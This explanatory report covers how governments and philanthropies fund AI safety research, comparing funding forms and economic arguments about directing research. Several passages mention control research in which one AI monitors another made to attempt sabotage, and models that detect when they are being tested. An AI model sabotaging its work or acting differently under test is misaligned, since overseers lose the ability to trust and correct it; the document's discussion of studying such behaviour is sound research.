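# Public funding of AI safety research: how states pay for new ideas and what the evidence says

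## Who pays for AI safety research and in what forms

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including harm from misuse, failure and the loss of human control over them. Alignment research is the part concerned with making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. AI companies do some safety research themselves, and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the rest. In the last few years governments have begun to pay as well, through grants, agencies that hire an expert to run a programme, and their own laboratories. These governments want ideas that nobody has had yet, in a field whose members disagree about which ideas would help, and they have to settle in advance who chooses the questions and who gets the money.

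AI safety research covers many kinds of work. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists about research priorities using a list of 105 technical areas in 20 categories, which excluded policy and governance. Some researchers test whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon by giving it the questions and planning tasks that such a person would face. Others use one AI system to monitor another as it writes software. They make the monitored system attempt sabotage and count how often the monitor catches it. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, became known for this kind of work. Other researchers are mathematicians. *Funded projects*, a page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists specialists in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a program cannot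 break a stated rule. A test for dangerous abilities can produce results within months, but a new method of proof may take ten years, and it may either fail or stay useful for longer than any model now on sale.

### The payers and their sums

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what they spend on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to give staff numbers. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, roughly 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies called the estimate too low but again gave no figure. The count could be too high or too low, because it includes temporary fellows and people who hunt bugs for a reward but misses anyone without a public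 profile. It also goes out of date quickly. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and monitoring.

Headcount is a poor guide to spending because experiments on large models also use computing time. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If one per cent of that went to safety experiments, it would come to $500 million, but OpenAI has not published the true share, which could be much higher or lower. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead counts what the companies publish, and finds that the safety share of Anthropic's output fell markedly. Its author acknowledges that the real share of safety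 research may not have changed, and that Anthropic's product teams may simply have more to announce.

Philanthropic funders are more open. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was until recently called Open Philanthropy and is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a July 2026 digest that relies in places on guesswork, lists several smaller funders, including Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give up to $100 million in the year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which typically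 gives $30–40 million.

The largest uncertainty is how much the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, will spend on AI safety research. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, the foundation's head of AI resilience, expects it to invest more than $1 billion over a year, and $25 billion later on. But the $1 billion covers several programmes, and the $25 billion covers both medical research and "AI resilience", which ranges from model safety to the protection of young users.

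Judging by published sums, governments pay far less than philanthropic funders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, runs a fund for alignment research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the fund's first round at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK research funding agency ARIA has a budget of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving recently approved a single grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when it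 launched its alignment fund.

All these figures are hard to compare because their definitions differ widely. Transformer counted about $12 million of Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024, while the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports $168 million for the same year under a wider heading. The figures can also count the same dollar several times, because funders give to one another and share grantees. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes one non-profit laboratory whose backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For a government, this overlap raises the question of additionality, or how much research happens only because of public money. A state grant adds little if a foundation would have paid for the same project a month later.

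### Eight ways for a state to pay

An investigator-led grant pays for a project that the researcher proposes. The funder chooses among competing proposals, usually by peer review, in which other researchers in the field assess proposals or papers. A long personal award funds a researcher rather than a project, lasts several years and leaves its holder free to change direction. Block funding is a regular sum paid to an institution, which divides it internally. Curiosity-driven funding, which lets researchers choose their own questions without stating a use for the results, usually takes the form of long personal awards or block funding.

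A mission-oriented programme directs public funding to projects that are meant to reach a stated goal together. One way to choose the projects is the programme-manager model, in which one expert with a budget and a fixed term picks, steers and stops them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and ARIA both work this way. A prize rewards whoever produces a specified result, and a purchase commitment is a promise to buy, on agreed terms, a product that does not yet exist. A government laboratory employs researchers directly; AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff. A state can also provide computing time instead of cash.

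| Form | Who picks the question | Who picks the researcher | When the money moves | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator-led grant | The researcher, within the theme of the call | The funder, usually on reviewers' advice | In instalments during the project | The funder, if the researcher breaks the terms |
| Long personal award | The researcher, who may change it | A panel that judges the person | Yearly, for several years | The funder, usually only at a review or renewal |
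| Block funding | The institution and its staff | The institution, when it hires | Yearly, with no project attached | The institution; the state can only cut the whole sum |
| Mission-oriented programme | The state sets the goal, and applicants or managers break it into projects | The programme's panel or managers | During the projects, often in phases | The programme's managers, or a minister for the whole |
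| Programme-manager model | The manager | The manager | As projects pass milestones | The manager, at short notice |
| Prize or purchase commitment | The state, which specifies the result | Nobody; anyone may try | After the result | Only the researcher |
| Government laboratory | The laboratory's leaders, within a ministerial remit | The laboratory, as employer | Continuously, as salaries | The leaders or the minister |
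| Free computing time | The user, within the scheme's rules | An allocation committee | As machine hours during the work | The operator, who can end the allocation |

Funding schemes combine different forms of support. AISI's alignment fund offers investigator-led grants, computing credits and advice from the institute's own researchers. The body that provides the money can also be separate from the one that chooses the projects. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the selection of projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Companies often provide computing time too. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that in October 2026 Nvidia pledged Britain $250 million worth of computing time over five years. Nvidia says most of it will go to the wider community of safety and security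 researchers and the rest to university groups in Oxford and London. The dollar value is Nvidia's own figure, and laboratories cannot use computing time to pay salaries.

### One proposal from call to final report

A lecturer and a postdoctoral researcher who want £150,000 for a year's work on monitors of the kind described above could apply to AISI's Challenge Fund, an open call that the AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes stage by stage. AISI set the terms when it opened the fund in March 2025. It named four security challenges, limited funding to between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, and required applicants to belong to a university or a non-profit organisation. Within those limits, the pair would choose their own question.

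They send in a short expression of interest, and within two to four weeks AISI tells them whether they are on the shortlist. Most applicants to most funders would now write the full proposal alone. Here a member of AISI's staff, the research sponsor, works through it with them for about two weeks, so the funder has a second chance to shape the question. The proposal must also make a case for additionality, since AISI asks for research that would not otherwise occur. AISI decides within four weeks of receiving the full application. Eight to ten weeks have passed, which is quick for a state. (It is slow next to Coefficient Giving, which approved $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation; a typical grant there needs sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.)

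The two sides sign an agreement and hold a kick-off meeting within two weeks. AISI then pays monthly in arrears if the pair report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Their university therefore pays the wages first and claims them back later, which a large university can do more easily than a three-person charity.

Suppose that in the fifth month a new generation of models appears, and the pair find that these models can detect when they are being tested. The planned experiment is no longer very useful. Because payment depends on the milestones, the pair must ask AISI to agree to new ones at the next progress meeting. The holder of a long personal award would change the experiment that afternoon. A programme manager might double the budget or end the project, and a contestant for a prize would have to continue at their own expense or give up. In this case AISI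 agrees to the new milestones. At the end of the year, the pair submit a final report and AISI pays the last month's costs. AISI now knows that the pair did what they promised, but it cannot tell from the report whether any AI system in use is safer as a result.

### Why safety research is hard to fund

That last gap exists partly because the best result of safety research is a disaster that does not happen, which no funder can count. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked specialists how far a solution in each research area would cut the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Fifty-three people answered, each for a handful of areas, so the top-ranked area ranks first on the basis of three or four ratings. All but one of the 53 could name at least one direction that was both important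 and tractable. Eight areas looked important but intractable at that level of funding, including eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to output what it has worked out internally. A funder that insists on visible progress within two years will pass over these areas. Even technical success can be contentious, since some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, an effect called capability spillover.

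Access is another obstacle, and money alone does not remove it. OpenAI holds that the leading developers are best placed for research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing, and that outsiders are still needed for ideas that fit no company's plans. This division of labour is fair for game theory or cryptography, where a researcher needs little more than time, but it works badly for anyone who wants to check a company's claims. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal test suites, internal monitoring, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have declined to share any of this, and free computing time would not have given METR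 access to the company's models or records. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly recommend that governments subsidise access to the models themselves.

AI is also advancing quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later, which is about as long as the imagined project takes from its first form to its final report. A study of one model's weaknesses can therefore be out of date before the last payment, though a theorem would not be. A funder can respond by offering shorter grants, letting researchers change course, or favouring questions that do not depend on current models, and each response suits a different form of payment.

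Several kinds of evidence bear on which form of funding works best. In a controlled experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random, for example by giving some reviewers a proposal with the applicant's name on it and others the same proposal without. Any difference beyond chance is then the effect of the name, but few funders allow experiments with large sums, and the outcome measured is often a reviewer's score rather than a discovery. Partial randomisation, in which funders draw lots among proposals that have passed a quality check, applies the same method to real grants. A natural experiment uses an accident, a rule or a cut-off that assigned money almost at random. If a funder pays for every proposal that scores 80 and none that scores 79, the two groups of applicants are nearly alike, so comparing their later work shows what the grant did for applicants near the line, though not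 for those far above it. A case history follows one programme through documents and interviews. It can show that a result is possible and how a decision led to it, but not what would have happened without the programme, and historians rarely write about programmes that produced nothing. State programmes for AI safety are only a few years old, so the experiments come almost entirely from other sciences. A finding from medicine, where trials can test whether a drug works, may not hold for alignment, where no such trial exists.

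## Arguments over whether a state can direct research

Economists in the late 1950s and early 1960s explained why private companies would pay for too little research, and most later defences of public funding start from their explanation. Scientists were already arguing in the 1930s over the separate question of whether a state that pays for research can also usefully decide what researchers work on.

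### Why companies pay for too little research

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) why companies may not fund basic research that is worth paying for. A company pays for research when it expects to earn more than the research costs, but society should pay whenever the benefit to everybody exceeds the cost. Companies can seldom collect the whole benefit of basic research, because nobody knows in advance who will use the findings. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who was studying cholera in chickens when he gave some birds a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill and recovered. Later, to avoid wasting the birds, he gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. Pasteur changed his plans to find out why, and the answer led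 to new vaccines. A poultry company that had paid for the work would have collected almost none of the vaccines' value.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, traced the shortfall to the nature of knowledge. Knowledge is expensive to produce and nearly free to copy, so any price above zero excludes people who could have used it, while a price of zero leaves the inventor with nothing. It is also hard to own. Someone who discovers that a metal resists heat can hardly charge a chemist who then tests related metals. Research is risky too, and no insurer would cover a laboratory against failure, because the laboratory would then have less reason to succeed. Ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth until she has heard it, and by then she has no need to pay. Arrow concluded that companies would underinvest in research,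 especially basic research, whose main use is in further research.

He also suspected a bias against large advances. To illustrate with invented figures, competing manufacturers make a product for £10 and sell it at £10. Buyers take 100 units and would take 50 more for each £1 cut in price. An inventor who cuts the cost to £9 can charge the manufacturers £1 a unit, so the price stays at £10 and the inventor collects the whole gain of £100. If the invention instead cuts the cost to £2, the most profitable fee is £5 a unit, which lowers the price to £7 and raises sales to 250. The inventor earns £1,250, and buyers gain a further £525 that the inventor cannot collect. If the method cost £1,500 to develop, the inventor would lose money even though the total gain of £1,775 exceeded the cost.

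Some free-market writers reject the argument altogether. The biochemist Terence Kealey holds that science would do better without government support, though the reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* finds his reading of history wide but selective. Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* points to inventions by outsiders with no large organisation behind them, such as the gyro-compass, invented by a young art historian. But the same list includes penicillin, insulin and the cyclotron, which all came out of university laboratories. It is therefore better evidence against big corporate laboratories than against Arrow, who thought that individual talent counted for more than the firm. National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews the theoretical objections and still finds that the evidence supports the presumption that too little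 private research is done. The size of the shortfall is harder to establish because, as Summers notes, the benefits spread so widely that they are hard to measure.

### What companies gain from safety research

Some safety research pays for itself in sales, because customers want a model that follows its instructions and doesn't leak their data. Nelson expected companies with many product lines to fund more basic research than others, because they could use unexpected results in more products. The developer of a model that serves banks, hospitals and programmers is in that position. Government funding for reliability research would therefore largely replace money the company would have spent itself.

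Evidence that a product should be delayed is at the other extreme. Suppose that a test costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of revealing a serious flaw. Finding the flaw would delay the release by three months and cost the company $300 million in sales. Missing it would cause $5 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Even if the lost sales count as a loss to society, the test is worth an average of $470 million to society and minus $10 million to the company, before subtracting the price of the test. These figures are invented, but a company loses by finding a flaw whenever the delay costs it more than its own share of the harm. It then has a financial reason to avoid testing, not just to spend too little on it. Managers may still run the test out of conscience or because their staff insist on it, but they would be acting against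 the company's financial interest.

Legal liability is an alternative to public funding. If the law made the company pay for a fifth of the damage, the same test would be worth $70 million to it, and it would need no grant. Liability costs taxpayers less, but it works only if a court can trace the harm to the product and the company can pay the damages, and neither is likely in the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the two basic tools for a government that wants more research. Property rights do little here, since hardly anyone would buy a licence to use the finding that a product is dangerous. The remaining options are a subsidy or a public laboratory that does the testing itself.

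Arrow's reasoning has two limits in this field. First, he called for money from the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", which could be a foundation as well as a ministry. His theory therefore supports non-commercial funding in general, and a state still has to show that its money adds research that would not otherwise happen. Second, Arrow assumed that knowledge should be free to everyone who can use it. That is a poor rule for a list of the questions on which a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, or for a safety technique that also makes models much more capable. In such cases, prices leave out the harm to outsiders, so the market may supply too much.

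### Choosing the problem, the approach or the result

People who argue over whether a state can direct research often mean different things by "direct". A state might choose the problem, for example by asking for ways to catch an AI system that sabotages its own work. It might choose the approach, by funding only monitors built from a second AI system and rejecting researchers who would rather examine the first system's inner workings. Or it might choose the result, by deciding in advance what researchers will find or setting a deadline for a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make.

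John Desmond Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, wanted society to choose which problems scientists work on. Bernal (1938) made the case in an essay, *The Social Function of Science*, which he expanded into a book of the same name the following year. He argued that hunger, much disease and most drudgery persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems, and that a serious, well-funded scientific effort could remove them. The reviewer in The Spectator (1939) thought a passage on these needless evils could stand as the theme of the whole book. Bernal claimed less for planners than his opponents assumed, even though he wrote of "conscious control of the whole of social life". He expected science to bring unpredictable changes, placed the making of discoveries outside scientific method, and wrote that scientists collaborate on advice rather than orders. The essay has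 almost nothing on how a planning body would turn a social need into a research project, which funders have to do regularly.

The chemist Michael Polanyi became Bernal's best-known opponent. Beddelem dates his involvement to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union, where the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin told him that comprehensive planning of science was compatible with a limited academic freedom. Polanyi (1962) later replied in *The Republic of Science* by comparing research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish quickly. If the helpers divide the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces fit. If each has a full set, the group does little better than its best member would alone. They do best working in sight of one another, because each piece placed shows someone else where the next might go. A supervisor who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person.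 Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate themselves in the same way by reading one another's published results.

Polanyi argued that money should follow scientific opinion. No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements keep standards consistent from astronomy to medicine. He admitted that the system sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but thought the risk worth taking. He did not think a government could improve on it by aiming at public benefit: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945 a radio panel asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, and the atomic bomb exploded within months.

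The jigsaw analogy is a strong argument against a central authority choosing the approach, since the next useful step depends on what many people have just noticed, but a weak one against it choosing the problem. The helpers in the analogy were given their puzzle and told to hurry. The story about relativity shows that nobody in 1905 could have foreseen the atomic bomb, yet the bomb also came from a programme in which the American government set the goal and hired thousands of people to reach it. Polanyi allowed that scientists may turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories from his argument. Fehér explains that he was distinguishing pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks what is useful.

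That line excludes a great deal of research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, observes that most modern research, including university research, is in fields defined by practical problems, such as oncology and computer science. Alignment research is also in such a field. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, likewise takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but wants a more moderate version of his conclusions.

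Polanyi's only administrative example is also weak. In 1945 the committee that financed British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, for lists of neglected subjects. The society's committees of scientists produced vague suggestions, and the final letter to the universities made seven recommendations that had almost no effect. One called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, the university's professor of physical chemistry. He took the episode as proof that no central authority could improve on spontaneous growth. But the lists came with no budget, so the episode hardly shows what happens when a funder names a subject and pays for it.

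Polanyi's theory is more useful for the conditions it sets. Researchers must be able to see one another's work, but AI companies keep much of theirs private, as METR found at Anthropic. Polanyi also warned that research stagnates where no sound scientific opinion exists to judge it. AI safety research is young and divided, so a funder that defers to peers may be relying on a few people's guesses. Polanyi's premises therefore suggest that a state could do some good before picking any project by paying for open results and for enough researchers to form a sound scientific opinion.

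Vannevar Bush, who had run American research during the Second World War, proposed a compromise between state planning and scientific freedom. *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) asked the government to fund basic research on a large scale in peacetime. The state would set the total budget and the broad purposes, which were health, security and prosperity, while scientists chose the problems and approaches. A new foundation would give grants and contracts to universities, run no laboratories of its own, and leave control of the research to the institutions it funded. Cato Institute (2020) suggests that Bush was motivated by fear of losing the corps of scientists he had recruited for the war. That may be true, but it would not make his proposal wrong. President Truman vetoed a bill for such a foundation in 1947 because its director would not have answered to the president. Congress created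 the National Science Foundation only in 1950, with more political control.

According to the Cato Institute (2021), the Soviet satellite Sputnik discredited Bush's model as a source of military technology. In 1958 the United States set up ARPA, later DARPA, to start from a technological goal and fund whatever science it required. The country has used both systems ever since. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Atkinson (2026) urged Congress to abandon investigator-led basic research as the dominant model. He acknowledged that it had worked in the past but argued that competition with China now requires a different approach.

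### Missions and their critics

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, has made the best-known recent case for beginning with a goal. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), she argued that governments do much more than repair market failures. American agencies paid for the internet, satellite positioning and other technologies behind the smartphone when private investors found them too risky, and this created new markets. Her 2018 report to the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, turned this argument into criteria for a mission-oriented programme. The goal should matter to the public and be ambitious but realistic, with a measurable target and a date. The programme should involve several disciplines and industries and support many competing bottom-up solutions. Such a mission directs which problem researchers work on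 but leaves the approach open. Setting a date comes close to directing the result too, which does harm if officials have to pretend they met the target, but not if the government learns from missing it.

Her critics doubt that governments choose goals well. Nelson had raised the difficulty in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), where he asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not cure the poverty of its inner cities. Everyone could tell whether the landing had succeeded and few people stood to lose by it, whereas people disagreed about what would count as a cure for poverty and every proposed cure had opponents. Parts of AI safety resemble the Moon landing, but the overall goal is closer to curing poverty. A government can ask for a monitor that catches 99 per cent of planted sabotage attempts and check whether it has one. It cannot check in the same way whether advanced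 AI has become safe, and people who disagree about whether to slow development will also disagree about the target.

Another worry is capture by interested parties. *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), edited by Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, collects arguments that large missions attract firms skilled at winning subsidies and that politicians choose goals for their appeal. Safety programmes are exposed to capture because the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them. A company that helps to pay, as OpenAI did for AISI's alignment fund, has good reason to prefer a mission to improve reliability over one to investigate grounds for delay, even if it takes no part in choosing the projects. Without the companies, the programme would lose their knowledge and access to their models. A government can limit capture by taking their advice on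 methods but choosing the research problems itself.

The hardest criticism to answer is that states are slow to end failing projects. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Cohen and Noll examined six American programmes to develop commercial technology and found that political support often outlasted the technical case. Congress authorised a breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee in 1970 and did not cancel the unfinished plant until 1983, after spending well over $1 billion on it. By the time engineers and economists had turned against the reactor, contractors and their workers depended on it, and both groups had representatives in Congress.

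The choice of approach makes this worse, as an older example from aircraft buying shows. Charles Hitch of RAND, in a comment printed with Arrow's paper, described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, the Air Corps flew them against one another, and the winner received a production contract. By the 1950s development had become so expensive that the Air Force usually chose among drawings instead. Companies exaggerated what their designs would do, the Air Force tended to favour the optimists, and after the award it depended on one supplier with no competitor left. Arrow recommended the opposite for research, beginning with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information came in. Safety research can often afford this, because a year's work on monitors costs about as much as the grant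 imagined earlier and far less than a bomber. Mazzucato's requirement of many competing solutions has the same purpose. Whether managers actually drop the less promising projects depends on their terms of office and on who complains, which a mission statement does not determine.

### The wrong questions at the right level of spending

More recent economists have found a reason for states to direct research that does not depend on how much a country spends. Suppose that two teams can each work on one of two problems. Solving the first is worth £100 million and solving the second £60 million, and a team has an even chance of solving whichever it takes on. If both solve the same problem, each has an even chance of being first and taking the reward. Both teams choose the larger problem, because each can expect £37.5 million even when the other is working on it, more than the £30 million it could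 expect from working alone on the smaller one. Together they produce £75 million on average, but they would have produced £80 million with the same people and budget if they had split up. Each team counts the reward it might win and ignores the part that it takes from the other.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) developed a theory of this crowding in *On the Direction of Innovation*. In their model, problems remain open until somebody solves them, and competition draws too many researchers to the most rewarding ones too early. The same reasoning applies when the reward is prestige, since the scientist who publishes first takes most of the credit. Safety researchers who want a paper this year have reason to test the newest AI model, as many others are doing, and to avoid the areas that O'Brien's specialists called important but intractable.

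Daron Acemoglu's work on directed technical change adds the effect of market size. In his models, inventors go where they can sell most, and each advance makes the next one in the same line easier. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), written with three colleagues, applies this to energy. Dirty technology starts ahead and attracts the researchers, so clean technology stays behind. If clean energy can replace dirty energy closely enough, a temporary subsidy for clean research, together with a tax on pollution, can permanently shift inventors to clean technology. AI is similar in that research on capabilities has a larger market than research on safety. But clean power eventually sells to the customers who used to buy coal power, while evidence that a model is dangerous has no buyer, so research to produce that evidence would need a permanent subsidy.

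These models support having the state choose problems, and they counter the claim that researchers left to themselves will spread out sensibly. They do not show that researchers will follow the money if a funder names a neglected topic, which depends on how hard it is for a scientist to change fields. They also do not show which problems the state should choose. Bryan and Lemus, in *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), found that firms both race towards easy projects and neglect the value of their inventions to later inventors. To correct both errors together, a planner has to know how much the inventions that nobody is pursuing would be worth. This is close to Polanyi's objection, although Bryan and Lemus think that intervention could help. In safety research, the best available substitute for that knowledge is O'Brien's small survey of specialists.

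## Models of how the payment rule changes what researchers propose

Even after a funder chooses a problem, researchers decide what to propose, and the terms of payment affect their choices. Several economists and scientists have modelled this effect mathematically. Their models are highly simplified, and few of the figures in them come from real grant programmes, but they explain why some terms lead researchers to propose cautious projects even when the funder has asked for bold ones.

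### Paying people to try something new

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who chooses between two methods in each of two periods. The known method has a known probability of success. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success would show that it is better than the known method. Manso calls using the known method in both periods exploitation. Exploration means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it succeeds and returning to the known method if it fails.

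To put invented figures on this, suppose that a researcher has two years and that the known method works half the time. There is a 40 per cent chance that the new method is sound, in which case it always works. Otherwise it never does. Two years of the known method bring one success on average. Exploration brings 1.1: 0.4 in the first year, another 0.4 in the second year if the method proved sound, and 0.3 from the cases where it failed and she went back. Manso derives a general rule. Write p for the known method's chance of success, q for the new method's chance at the first attempt, and r for its chance once it has succeeded. Exploration is better when

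q ≥ p − p(r − p) / (1 + r − p).

In the example p is 0.5 and r is 1, so the new method is worth trying if its first attempt has at least a one in three chance of succeeding. The term after the minus sign is how much early success is worth giving up to learn. It grows if the researcher has more years to use what she learns, or colleagues who can use it too.

The funder cannot see which method the researcher uses and can pay only by results. Suppose also that learning the new method takes extra work that she would pay £2,000 to avoid. With a bonus of £10,000 for each success, she can expect £10,000 from the known method and £11,000 from exploring. Subtracting £2,000 for the extra work leaves £9,000 from exploring, so she stays with the known method. If the funder instead pays £20,000 for a success in the second year and nothing for one in the first, the known method still brings £10,000 on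 average. Exploring brings £14,000, because it gives her a 70 per cent chance of succeeding in the second year. That leaves £12,000 after the extra work, so she explores. If the funder paid the £20,000 for a first-year success instead, exploring would bring only £8,000, and she would avoid it even if it took no extra work.

Manso's best contract for exploration likewise pays nothing for an early success. The known method is more likely to succeed early, so rewarding early success favours it. The funder also learns more by waiting. In the example, a quarter of the people who use the known method succeed once and then fail, and nobody who explores does. A researcher who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The contract may even pay for an early failure if the new method is so likely to fail at first that such a failure is better evidence of exploration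 than two successes in a row. It must then pay well for later success too, or the researcher could collect the money by doing nothing.

Contract length also matters. For exploitation, a series of one-year contracts works as well as one long contract. For exploration, the series always costs more. It fails altogether if the new method takes enough extra effort, because rewarding early success leads the researcher to use the known method, while rewarding early failure leads her to idle. Manso finds no general answer on whether the funder should threaten to stop the money after a failure, because the threat discourages both idleness and new methods. He also finds that researchers who explore need prompt feedback. Five years of secure money with a frank review each year fits his results better than five annual grants.

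Manso wrote about company executives, not scientists. He and Florian Ederer ran a laboratory experiment and found that tolerating early failure and rewarding later success motivated people to innovate (summarised in Manso's *Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). He later helped to test the theory on scientists with long awards. A harder problem for safety research is that the model assumes everyone can recognise a success.

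In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom applied similar reasoning to academic careers. In their model, other scientists see a researcher's publications but not how hard she worked or how big a risk she took, so a project that produced nothing may have been a bold idea with bad luck or the result of laziness. Any reward for publishing that makes people work also makes them avoid projects that may yield nothing to publish. Very large rewards for great discoveries would make scientists willing to take more risk, but scientists set the customs of their own profession and don't want their livelihoods to be that uncertain. In one numerical example, they accept about a fifth less scientific output than they could have produced. The proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the special case in which effort affects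 nothing but the chance of publishing, and the model treats all scientists as identical.

The distortion disappears in the model if effort is visible, because scientists can then be paid the same whatever they find. This is a point in favour of the close supervision at AISI's Challenge Fund. AISI can see from monthly reports and a research sponsor whether a team is working, so it can pay for projects that fail despite real effort. Applicants know that a funder can't tell whether a failed team was working if it never visits and judges their next application by the papers from their last grant.

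### The cost of competing

Payment terms also affect how much time researchers spend applying for funding. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant call as a contest. Each scientist has an idea whose value the funder cannot see, so the funder ranks written proposals. A strong proposal takes longer to write than a weak one, but less time if the idea is good, so the ranking reveals something about the ideas. Each scientist keeps improving her proposal until the research she gives up outweighs the increase in her chances of funding.

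If there are about as many grants as good ideas, people with good ideas can win with little effort. As grants become scarcer, applicants have to put more work into their proposals to stay above the funding cutoff. With perfect reviewers, the lowest-ranked winner would spend effort worth as much to her as the grant, and if only one of a great many applicants could win, the research lost to writing proposals would cancel the whole benefit. Real reviewers struggle to tell the best proposals apart, and in this model that reduces wasted effort, since applicants gain little from polish that reviewers don't notice. Prestige increases the waste, because a scientist who also wants the grant to help her get promoted will spend more time on it than the research is worth. With few enough awards, the programme can then leave science worse off.

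Suppose that 500 researchers compete for 50 awards and each spends 15 days applying. Fifteen days is realistic, since *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed astronomers and psychologists and found that lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal. Together the applicants spend 7,500 days, or 150 days per award. If an award funds one person for a year of 220 working days, the time spent applying is about two thirds of the time funded. If it funds three people for three years, the figure is under 8 per cent. Long forms are therefore most wasteful for small grants, such as those from AISI's Challenge Fund.

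The best-known measurement comes from *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013), which used survey answers from 285 applicants to Australia's main medical research scheme. It estimated that an average proposal took 34 working days and that all 3,727 proposals in 2012 took 550 working years. The scheme made 731 awards, so applicants spent about 173 working days per award. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. The salaries for this time came to AU$66 million, or 14 per cent of the funding budget, not counting reviewers and administrators.

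A loss of 14 per cent is large, but far too small to cancel the benefit of the grants. Gross and Bergstrom chose their parameters to illustrate the model, not from data, so the Australian figure is a better guide to the size of the loss. It may even overstate the waste. According to *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, applicants spend 14 per cent of their application time on background reading and preliminary analysis and another 14 per cent on research design, and a project needs much of that work anyway. The Australian figure also comes from a scheme that funded one proposal in five. In a scheme that funded one in twenty, the same effort per proposal would cost four times as much per award.

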